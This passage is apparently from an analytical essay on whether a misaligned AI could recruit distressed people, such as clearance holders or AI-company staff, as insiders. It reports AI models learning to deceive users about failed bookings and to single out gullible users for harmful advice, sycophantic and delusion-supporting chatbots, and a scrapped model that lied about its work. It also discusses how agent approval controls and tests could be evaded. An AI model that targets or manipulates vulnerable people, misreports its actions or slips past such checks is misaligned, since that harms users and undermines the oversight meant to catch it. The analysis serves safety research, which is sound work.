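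The number of people in crisis at any time is also unclear. In *The Insider Espionage Threat*, an older essay for US security staff, Heuer thinks that many people, "perhaps most people", at some time face stress that threatens their self-image, such as serious money trouble, dismissal or rejection by a spouse. Those who cope badly may drink, become unproductive or attempt suicide, and some harm their employer in ways that range from absenteeism to espionage. Heuer gives no yearly rate for such events, and any figure would depend on how severe a crisis must be to count.

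### A worked example

A rough estimate is still possible. In the illustrative calculation below, only the numbers of known offenders and security clearances come from records, and the other figures are assumptions.

Wilder reports that 1,220,678 top-secret clearances were active in 2015. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* gives the same figure for people who had actual access to top-secret information on 1 October that year. Another 142,805 were eligible but had no current access. The calculation then runs as follows:

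1. The 67 known offenders who began between 1990 and 2015 work out at about 2.6 a year.
2. Suppose that one top-secret clearance holder in ten has a severe crisis each year. That makes about 122,000 people.
3. Suppose that every offender came from this group. The rate of offending among people in crisis would then be about 1 in 47,000 a year.
4. Suppose that an approach by an AI multiplied this rate by ten, to about 1 in 4,700. Then 10,000 approaches would yield about two helpers.

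Two is an average, so if each approach succeeded or failed independently, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of getting no helper. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the average.

| Change to the assumptions | Helpers from 10,000 approaches |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| Nine undetected offenders for every known one | 21 |
| Only offenders with a current clearance count | 1.2 |
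| One offender in three was in crisis | 0.7 |
| One clearance holder in five has a severe crisis each year | 1.1 |
| One clearance holder in twenty does | 4.2 |
| The pool is everyone with access at any clearance level | 0.9 |
| An approach doubles the rate | 0.4 |
| An approach multiplies the rate by 100 | 21 |

Herbig acknowledges that some spies go undetected. According to her list, Larry Wu-Tai Chin began spying for China in 1952 and remained free until his arrest in 1985, and Ben-Ami Kadish began spying for Israel in 1979 and remained free until 2008. Some people who began after 1990 were therefore probably still undiscovered in 2015. Herbig calls it heartening that the share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37 percent in the earliest group to 18 percent in the latest, but undetected spies cast some doubt on this finding too. Somebody who started in 2012 could not have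 reached five years by 2015, and a skilled spy who started in 2000 may not be on the list at all. The ratio of nine undetected spies to every known one is only a guess, chosen to show how much undetected spies could matter.

However, 44 percent of the latest group of offenders had no clearance, so a calculation about clearance holders should use about 1.4 offenders a year rather than 2.6. The others, a little over one a year, came from a US adult population of more than 200 million. For an ordinary American without a clearance, the known rate of espionage would still be very low even if it rose a thousandfold. Neither rate applies neatly to the staff of a private AI company, who may guard something very valuable without holding a clearance.

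Some offenders also held only a lower clearance. Hassan Abujihaad, a US Navy signalman who sent a jihadist website the planned route of his battle group, held a secret-level clearance. About 2.87 million people had access at some level in 2015. Using that number as the pool cuts the yield to less than one. The number of clearances in 2015 is also a poor stand-in for the whole period from 1990, because the total will have risen and fallen over that time.

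The assumption that every offender was in crisis favours the AI. If one in three offenders was in crisis, roughly the share with recorded debt trouble, the yield falls to 0.7. If one in ten was, the same share as among all clearance holders, the yield falls to 0.2, and targeting people in crisis would work no better than approaching clearance holders at random.

Changing several assumptions at once moves the answer much further. A sceptic might count only offenders with clearances, suppose that a third of them were in crisis, and assume that an approach doubles the rate of betrayal. The AI would then need about 127,000 approaches for each helper, which is more than the number of clearance holders in crisis in a year. A supporter might assume that there are nine undetected spies for every known one and that an approach multiplies the rate by a hundred. One approach in 47 would then succeed.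 Both sets of assumptions are defensible, and their results differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

If the AI approached every clearance holder in crisis, it would gain about 26 helpers a year on the original assumptions, whether a tenth of all holders were in crisis or a hundredth. If severe crises are rarer, the AI needs fewer approaches to find the same helpers. Knowing who is in crisis therefore mainly reduces the number of people the AI has to approach, any of whom might report it.

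Choosing people more accurately would help an AI only modestly. If it picked out 90 percent of future offenders and wrongly picked out only 5 percent of everyone else, it would select about 61,000 of 1.22 million clearance holders, two or three of whom would have gone on to offend that year. With the same tenfold effect, 10,000 approaches to people on this list would yield about four helpers instead of two. Wilder describes this problem of false positives for security staff, and it affects a recruiter in the same way.

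### When somebody asks

The calculation is based mostly on people whom nobody had approached. A supporter of the argument can reply that an AI needs only people who would say yes if asked, and that there may be many more of them than the two or three a year who would have turned to spying anyway. On this view, the tenfold effect is an arbitrary guess rather than a cautious one, and the true figure could be in the hundreds.

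Heuer writes that most people with access to secrets have the opportunity to betray them and many have a motive, but that moral values, loyalty and fear of getting caught stop them. Simply being asked removes none of these. A recruiter with millions of users could do very well if people in crisis refrain mostly because nobody has asked them, but would-be spies have already had someone to approach. In all three of Herbig's groups, the most common way to volunteer was to contact a foreign embassy, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watches the most likely ones. A recruiter may also offer a justification or a promise of safety, and could wear down the scruples Heuer describes.

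Of the known spies since 1990, 39 volunteered and 27 were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the 27, friends recruited eight, and relatives recruited three. Foreign services therefore recruited only about a quarter of all the spies in this period. Heuer gives nearly the same proportion for an earlier period, but he seems to have used an earlier version of the same database, so his figure adds little independent support.

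Asking may work more often than this suggests, because Herbig's study counts only the approaches that succeeded and leaves out people who said no. If foreign services approached very few people, recruiting a quarter of the spies this way would be an impressive return. If they approached 1,000 clearance holders a year, for example, sixteen known successes in 26 years would mean that about one approach in 1,600 worked, which is 29 times the rate of 1 in 47,000 for unprompted people in crisis. If they approached only 100 a year, about one in 160 would have worked, or 290 times the unprompted rate. If they approached 10,000 a year, the rate would be only three times the unprompted one.

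The tenfold effect in the worked example corresponds to about 2,900 approaches a year. Heuer writes that foreign buyers struggle to find a willing American seller and must work secretly and very carefully, which suggests that they make few approaches and choose their targets well. If so, a human recruiter's effect could be much larger than tenfold. But part of that effect would come from the choice of targets, and from money and meetings that an AI might be unable to offer.

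Detailed accounts of people who refused are scarce. One concerns the daughter of the Navy spy John Walker. Wilder writes that after she enlisted in the Army in 1978, Walker offered her "a great deal of money" to seek a position in Army communications and gave her $100 as a start. She refused, but he kept asking. After she had left the Army, he went to her home with Jerry Whitworth, a friend who was already spying for him, to ask again, and she turned him down. He later sent her $500, which he called an advance from his "man in Europe", but she never agreed to spy.

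She gave up custody of her only child during her divorce because her husband had threatened to tell the FBI about her father if she fought for it. Wilder does not say whether her father tried to recruit her before, during or after the divorce, so her case is not clear proof that a person in crisis can hold out against a recruiter. It does at least show that a troubled life, an offer of money and her father's persistence were not enough to recruit her.

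Whitworth, Walker's brother Arthur and his son Michael all became spies, so Walker recruited three of the four people Wilder describes him approaching. That rate is thousands of times higher than the one in the worked example. But Walker knew all of them well, and Michael, who was 20, said his main motive was to be like his father. Across Herbig's three groups, friends and relatives brought in 30 of the 87 recruits, although they presumably had far fewer people to ask than any intelligence service. If approaches work because of closeness, an AI's success would depend more on whether people in crisis trusted it as they would a friend than on how many of them it could reach.

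## What AI systems know about users in crisis, and whether they would target them

People in serious trouble talk to chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of the company's users who show signs of an emergency in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts these percentages into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

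| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The total lies between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and about 3 million, if they don't overlap at all. The figures date from October 2025, and OpenAI warned that they might change significantly as its methods improved and its users changed.

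OpenAI also warns that a detector for something this rare will flag some people who are fine. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector caught 90 percent of the 1.2 million people with suicidal plans and wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users. It would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 800,000 wrongly. Such mistakes would be riskier for a misaligned AI than for OpenAI, because people will probably ignore a helpline number they don't need but may report being asked to steal.

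These estimates don't measure the kind of personal crisis Wilder describes. A man who faces bankruptcy and calmly asks how to explain it to his wife shows none of the three signs. Probably far more people than the table suggests tell a chatbot about a divorce, a dismissal or a large debt, but OpenAI's figures don't show how many.

Emotional attachment may matter more than distress to an AI seeking helpers, if people betray a trust mainly for someone they feel close to. The most promising candidates would be both distressed and attached. About 1,800 of the 800 million users would show both suicidal planning and strong attachment in a given week if the two signs were unrelated, and 1.2 million would if the signs always occurred together. The true number is probably well above 1,800, because lonely and desperate people have more reason than others to become attached to a chatbot.

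Few of these people would have access to anything valuable. In 2015, 1.22 million Americans had top-secret access. If all of them used ChatGPT every week and showed the three signs as often as other users, between 1,800 and 4,500 would show at least one in a given week. The real number is probably smaller, since some don't use ChatGPT and others would be careful about what they told it.

### What one model can see

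OpenAI's servers store conversations with a huge number of people, but the model answering one user does not receive other users' conversations. A company runs many copies of a model at once, and each copy works from the text it receives for that reply. This text includes the company's instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes or documents that other software adds.

The company itself can look across users, and OpenAI already sorts them by distress to protect them. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI had begun to send some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

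This sorting could hinder or help a misaligned AI, depending on which model was misaligned. If the ordinary model was misaligned, it would lose some of the most distressed users to another model just as they became most interesting to it. If the model receiving those users was misaligned, the company would do much of the searching for it by sending it one distressed person after another, even though it would never see two conversations together.

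To compare users directly, an AI would need access to their stored conversations. A company might give this access to an AI that searches the conversations for abuse, or an AI might break in. Either way, the AI would have far more access than a chatbot normally gets.

Information about many users can also reach a model more slowly, through training, because companies can use people's conversations and ratings to improve the next version. That version may have learned how people in crisis tend to respond, though it will not normally have a list of who they are. OpenAI does not by default train on data from its business and education workspaces. On personal plans, a setting controls whether eligible conversations are used for training.

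Memory lets a model collect more information about a user over time. If the user has turned it on, ChatGPT can draw on details it stored in earlier conversations and, where permitted, store new ones. A user who mentioned gambling debts in March and a separation in June might get a reply in September that takes both into account. Some sensitive sources and connected apps can prevent ChatGPT from storing new memories.

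Connected accounts can give an AI system information that the user never typed into the chat. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT*, eligible users can create tasks that run when a new message arrives in Gmail or Slack (a workplace messaging service), or when someone proposes or discusses a code change on GitHub (a site where programmers store and review code). A task can access only the connected account and the information that the user's permissions allow.

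An AI that can read a user's email and other accounts can more easily learn both that someone is in crisis and that they have useful access. An inbox may contain a divorce lawyer's bills as well as messages from an employer. A GitHub account may show that its owner can change an important piece of software. Email may also reveal the troubles of people who have never used the AI, such as a colleague who writes that he is about to lose his house.

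Employers can limit what staff connect to an assistant, and an assistant can't see secrets on a network with no internet connection. It might therefore know a lot about a weapons scientist's home life but almost nothing about her work. An engineer at an AI company is more exposed because he does more of his work on computers and accounts that an assistant could reach.

### Agents that can start the conversation

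A chatbot that only answers can't choose when to approach someone. It could hold back until the user returned in a worse state, and people in crisis may return often. But if Jeffrey Carney had owned one on the night he crossed into East Berlin, it could have influenced him only if he opened it. The personal agents that Meta and OpenAI launched in September 2026 can do more.

Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, reported that adults in the United States could use Meta's agent, Muse, through its own app or WhatsApp. Once a user gives it a goal, Muse helps to make a plan and then works on it, which may involve opening a browser, filling in forms or negotiating. It can also connect to and control a user's email, calendar and health information, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*. Meta's *Introducing Muse*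 (2026) says the agent "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that everyone's agent will work around the clock on their relationships, health, career and finances, among other things. Most of the crises that Wilder describes arise in one of these areas.

Users of OpenAI's agents, called Dots, give a dot a goal and set limits on what it may do alone (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). It can then work in the background and contact the user when it needs attention or more detail. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch announcement, adds that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and learns its user's preferences and way of thinking. Users can reach it by text message, by voice call or in ChatGPT. In early December, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps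 up fight with Meta Muse*). A dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user has connected.

According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots "find ways to help before you ask". One example is noticing that an internet bill has gone up and looking for a better deal. An agent that can do this could also notice a final demand from a lender and raise the subject that evening. It could notice that a job application had failed, or that the user had stopped replying to friends. So the argument about timing is more realistic for these agents than for an ordinary chatbot.

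OpenAI and Meta both limit what their agents may do. In OpenAI's example of a television that has dropped in price, the dot starts a refund request only after the user approves. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that American subscribers can approve a dot's purchases through a digital wallet. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Muse starts a job once the user has authorised it, and that a separate agent, Sentinel, helps check that Muse does nothing online without approval.

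These controls would make it harder for an agent to spend the user's money on a helper or write to a stranger without permission. They offer much less protection if the agent tries to recruit its own user, because messaging the user is part of its normal job and the user would carry out the harmful act himself. Requiring the user's approval is a weak safeguard in that case, because the agent could influence what the user approves of.

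Agents could also reach people other than their users. Keverenge reports that OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses so that users can copy them into conversations. A user's colleagues and friends could then get used to emailing with a dot, which would have whatever permissions OpenAI gives it.

Acting without a prompt doesn't let an agent compare users. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that each Muse user gets a separate virtual machine, a walled-off computer that runs as software on a larger one. Each dot also has its own computer in the cloud. An agent may therefore know when its user is most distressed without knowing whether someone else would be a better target. Fried reports that OpenAI envisions teams of dots eventually working together. If dots serving different employees at the same company could share what they knew, they could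 compare those employees.

### Learning to single out vulnerable users

An AI's knowledge of users' crises matters here only if the AI is inclined to exploit it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes the most relevant experiment, which tested what would happen if a company trained a chatbot to win its users' approval. The experiment used reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes responses more likely if they have earned a high score.

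The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. It held thousands of conversations with users played by other language models, and a language model also wrote most of the background for the conversations. The users rated its answers with something like a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then adjusted the model to make liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely, and repeated the process with the new version.

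The conversations came from four settings:

- **Therapy talk.** A user describes a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, steal or become violent, and wants encouragement to give in.
- **Booking assistance.** A user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails in a way that the user can't see.
- **Advice about an action.** A user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
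- **Political questions.** A user asks about a divisive subject in a way that gives away their own opinion.

At first, the researchers assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, theft and violence in the therapy conversations, sometimes with practical advice. It claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk people out of the trip so that the failure wouldn't come up. It left out the drawbacks of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political views. The original model had done almost none of this, though it gave some bad advice about harmful actions and tended to agree with users about politics.

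Not everyone who asks for help with an addiction wants a chatbot to encourage it, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with two groups of users. Background descriptions presented the "gameable" users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users approved when it encouraged them. The others were described as independent and preferred sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable group and to behave properly with the others, even when only 2 percent of users were gameable. It could give opposite advice to two users who differed only in character.

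#### Why this needs no plan

Training that rewards approval would produce this behaviour because it pushes the model toward using any clue that separates the 2 percent from everyone else. Suppose that the 2 percent always approve of encouragement and never of sound advice, and that the other 98 percent do the reverse. A model that treated everyone the same could win approval at most 98 percent of the time, by always giving sound advice. A model that told the two groups apart and gave each the response it preferred would win approval every time.

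This process can happen even if the model has no goal that involves the user after the conversation ends. The comparison between users happens during training, when feedback from thousands of conversations changes the model that all copies share, so no single copy needs to look at several users at once.

The researchers also let a model trained in this way write out its reasoning, hidden from the user, before it answered. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to deceive people for their supposed benefit. In rare cases, it gave openly harmful motives. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reached its answer, so this is not clear evidence of a plan. The researchers drew no firm conclusion about intent, but thought training had taught the model to find excuses for whatever earned a reward.

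#### How far the result reaches

All the users in the therapy setting had a problem, but the model treated 98 percent of them well. It had learned to pick out the users who were easily led, rather than everyone in trouble. This counts against the argument that a personal crisis makes someone an obvious target. It suggests that a model rewarded for influencing people would target users by whatever trait best predicted success, which might be dependence, loneliness or gullibility.

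The experiment also did not test whether the model would suggest a harmful act that a vulnerable person had not already considered. Users in the therapy setting already wanted to do the harmful thing. Users seeking advice were undecided, and the model did push them toward harm, but every user's feedback in that setting rewarded it for doing so, a setup Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. To give someone a final push toward an act that served its own goal, an AI would have to choose the act as well as find the right person.

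The users were simulated, and their descriptions probably contained clearer clues than most real conversations do. The result held even when the model was not told outright that a user was gullible, but real people are less consistent than characters written by a language model to fit a brief. Repeatedly running the experiment on real people in distress would have been unethical and expensive.

The models were also small. Llama-3-8B has about eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The researchers got similar harmful behaviour from Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, but these are still far weaker than the models behind Muse and Dots. A more capable model might be better at spotting vulnerable users, but it might also have had better safety training, so we can't predict the result from its size alone.

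Two percent is also about 13 times the share of ChatGPT users whom OpenAI flagged for strong emotional attachment. Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect fading in smaller groups, but the reward for singling people out shrinks as the group gets smaller. In the calculation above, a gameable group of 0.15 percent could raise approval by only 0.15 percentage points, and other parts of a company's training could easily outweigh that.

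The safeguards they tried are less reassuring. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when these made up to three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, with this filtering, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

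### Pleasing, exploiting and recruiting

An AI might do three distinct things with a vulnerable person. It might learn to please them, because training rewards their approval. It might exploit them to advance some further goal of its own. Or it might recruit them by getting them to act in the world to serve that goal.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the part of the model's training that kept flattery in check. Williams and colleagues had warned about this kind of reward five months earlier. However, OpenAI described a model that was too agreeable in general, not one that behaved well with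 most users and badly with a chosen few.

More capable models have also responded badly to simulated users. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic reported that models from both companies sometimes came to support the delusions of simulated users who seemed mentally unwell, often after pushing back at first. Again, the models had nothing evident to gain.

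The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment harmed gullible users and got higher ratings in return, so in one sense it exploited them for approval. But the researchers had trained it to seek approval. The experiment does not show a model using a person's weakness to get something else, such as money, a password or a copy of itself on another computer.

Neither that experiment nor the flattering update involved recruitment. The model that pressed a stranger to accept malicious code in July 2026 came closer to recruitment, but it did not exploit a crisis.

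#### From approval to recruitment

The mechanism that Williams and colleagues found could in principle work with a different reward. Suppose a company rewarded an agent for finishing tasks, and some tasks went faster when a person with a password helped. The agent might learn which people to ask and what to tell them. If people under strain agreed more often, it might learn to ask them first.

It would be very hard to train an AI to recruit insiders this way, though, because training can reinforce only what the model has already done successfully. Flattery can earn a reward in a single reply, but if only one recruitment attempt in several thousand led to a betrayal, and only after weeks of conversation, the model would have almost no successes to learn from. When Williams and colleagues tried training on longer conversations in their experiment, with up to ten steps, the process became unstable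 and produced no significant increase in harm over training on one or two steps.

The danger of recruitment therefore comes mainly from a model that could work out for itself that a certain user might be useful. Such a model would need a goal that a helper could serve, enough understanding of people to recognize an opportunity, and nothing in its training strong enough to stop it. It would not need practice at recruiting. We can infer little about whether any model has such a goal from evidence that chatbots flatter vulnerable people.

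#### What developers test for

Developers now test directly for some of this behaviour. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's test results show how much a model's behaviour toward distressed users can change between versions. The table gives the share of difficult test conversations in which an automated grader judged that the model behaved as OpenAI wanted.

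| Type of conversation | GPT-5 from August 2025 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail them, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Even so, the August version, released months after OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, responded in ways the company didn't want in nearly three quarters of the hardest conversations about severe symptoms. The clinicians who judged the answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

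Tests like these measure how a model treats distressed people, so they are more likely than general tests to find targeted harm. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models standard tests for flattery and toxic language and often saw little change. When only 2 percent of users in training were gameable, the trained models scored no differently from the original model. Safety training improved some models' scores, but those models continued to behave harmfully.

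Developers disagree about whether their safety frameworks should treat manipulation as a separate severe risk. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks its framework tracks, and said it would address it by other means, such as its rules for model and user behavior. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. DeepMind was mainly concerned with people who might misuse a persuasive model on a large scale. A model that manipulates people for its own ends would need some of the same skills, but testing those skills doesn't show whether the model would use them unprompted.

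Developers sometimes find deception before releasing a model. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarises a report by the newsletter Platformer, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. This resembles the false claims in the booking experiment, but the summary doesn't give the cause or mention vulnerable users. OpenAI launched Dots with an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which it described as much better aligned.

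A test for recruitment would have to vary the user's usefulness to the AI as well as their distress. Testers could give a model pairs of conversations that differed only in the user's job, such as one with a grieving florist and one with a grieving engineer at an AI company. A model that was merely sycophantic would have little reason to treat the two differently. If the model was warmer toward the engineer, discouraged her from talking to friends or asked more about her work, that would be much stronger evidence of recruitment than flattery alone. The test could still miss a model that recognised the test, or one that held back until a user's connected accounts confirmed that she really was an engineer.

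## Whether a chatbot can push a distressed person to act

An AI that found a user in crisis would still have to change what that person did. Researchers have measured how well chatbots change people's opinions and, more recently, how well they get people to take small actions such as signing a petition. The evidence about serious harm comes from a few court cases about people who confided in a chatbot and then allegedly attacked someone or set out to.

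### Changing opinions

Chatbots are now better than championship debaters at changing people's minds by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

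The humans were a strong comparison group. Fifty-six were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for another round after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

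| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Championship debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI shifted participants' opinions by about 13 points. Of those who had opposed a proposal before the conversation, 48 percent supported it afterwards.

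The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were associated with as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

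This kind of persuasion may not move someone to betray a trust. A man wondering whether to copy his employer's secrets already knows it is a crime, and 37 facts about something else are unlikely to change that. But an AI could use the same ability to convince him that his employer had wronged him or was endangering the public, and he might not notice which parts were false.

The recruitment argument also assumes that knowing about somebody's troubles makes them easier to persuade. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe conflicting evidence on this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that AI messages tailored to a person's psychological profile persuaded better than untailored ones. Hackenburg and others found in a large 2025 experiment, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, that personalisation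 made only a small difference. Neither study tested a chatbot that could draw on months of a user's confidences. If personalisation does add little, knowing users' secrets would help an AI more in choosing whom to approach than in persuading them.

Most of the effect on opinions wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI that needed a helper to stay loyal for a year would have to keep persuading him, which a chatbot he uses every day could do. The fading would matter little if the AI only needed him to do something that same evening.

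### Getting people to do something

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behavior rather than opinion. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity in real campaigns, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect from either.

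*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, give their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

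The petition experiments also suggest that changing people's opinions and getting them to act are separate skills. The researchers compared 15 combinations of model and method in the first experiment and eight methods in the second, and found no sign that those that changed opinions most also got the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the most successful approach, which let the model combine several methods. The choice of method therefore mattered less than whether people had the conversation at all.

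Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose most among people who already did. This fits the idea that a chatbot can prompt people who are already inclined to act. It suggests that an AI seeking helpers would have more success with an employee who already had a grievance against his company than with a loyal one whose wife had just left him.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had more mixed results with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to favour one side. Others only read cards that argued for one side. The researchers then tested two actions for each topic, and only two of the six differed reliably between the groups. People who had talked to the AI were more likely to sign a petition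 and to put bonus money into their chosen investments. They were not reliably more likely to donate, ask to see a financial or health adviser, or pay for a trial of a supplement. But the cards were also meant to persuade, so this was a harder comparison than the one in the petition experiments.

Some participants talked to a version of the model that was explicitly instructed to manipulate them. It used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies on public policy, compared with 8.8 percent for the version that had only the hidden goal, but it was usually no better at changing what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. Frightening people may backfire, or the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

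All these actions required little of the people who took them. The eight researchers surveyed by Levy and colleagues expected persuasion by a misaligned AI to raise the chance of a dangerous decision by 20 to 30 percentage points, about as much as today's models raise the chance that someone signs a petition. Either these researchers had much more persuasive systems in mind, or they underestimated how much harder it is to get someone to do something dangerous.

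A simple model can illustrate how the same conversation could affect both a common act and a rare one. Suppose people's willingness to act follows a bell curve, only those above a certain threshold act, and the conversation raises everyone's willingness by the same amount. If it raised the share of people who sign a petition from 40 to 60 percent, it would raise the rate of a rarer act from one in 47,000 people to about one in 6,000. The starting rate is the yearly rate of betrayal among clearance holders in crisis in the earlier worked example, and the roughly eightfold increase is close to the tenfold effect in that example. If the conversation had half as much effect on willingness to commit a serious crime, the increase would be about threefold.

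In this model, almost everyone starts so far below the threshold for committing a crime that the push leaves them well short of it. The model is crude because it treats treason and signing a petition as differing only in how much they demand. A person may not have signed a petition because they never thought about it, but people usually have strong reasons not to betray their country. The model also leaves out long relationships. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. A chatbot that someone has confided in for months might have some of a friend's influence.

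### Why nobody can test the harmful case

To test the argument directly, researchers would have to find people in crisis, have a chatbot urge them to commit a crime, and see who did it. Participants might be unable to consent freely, and explaining the experiment afterwards would not undo the crime. Akbulut and colleagues write that deliberately causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible. They invented the funds, the supplements and the organisations that asked for donations, and told participants this at the end. They also leave vulnerable people, companionship, mental health and romance to future research, although these matter most for recruitment through crisis.

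The psychologist Stanley Milgram came closer in the early 1960s. In his experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. In one version, 26 of 40 continued to the highest level. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a third as many did. Some volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake, and none had spent months in friendly conversation with the experimenter beforehand. The results still give some support to each side, because ordinary people will sometimes do serious harm when told to, but are much less likely to obey someone who isn't in the room.

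Researchers could more easily defend an experiment that tried to prevent harm. A company with a more careful version of its chatbot could give it to a random half of users first, then compare how often people in each half described an emergency. Fewer reports from users of the careful version would be good evidence that the older one had been making things worse. But the company would see only what users told the chatbot, and might never learn that one of them had hurt somebody.

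### Jonathan Gavalas

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, worked in his father's debt relief business. In March 2026 his father, Joel, sued Google for wrongful death, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had sent Jonathan on violent missions and coached him to kill himself. The following account of his conversations with Gemini comes from the family's allegations, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) and O'Brien's *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (2026).

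Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary things such as help with his writing. He was going through a divorce. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told O'Brien that Gavalas went to Gemini for comfort and to talk about video games.

The tone changed after he started using Gemini Live, which lets people talk to the chatbot aloud. Gemini adopted a persona he hadn't asked for, spoke as though it were deflecting asteroids from the Earth, and called him its husband and its king. He grew convinced that Gemini was a conscious being and that its captors were holding it in a warehouse close to the Miami airport. According to the complaint, quoted in Wallman's *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide*, Gemini persuaded him that they loved each other and that his task was to fight a war for its freedom.

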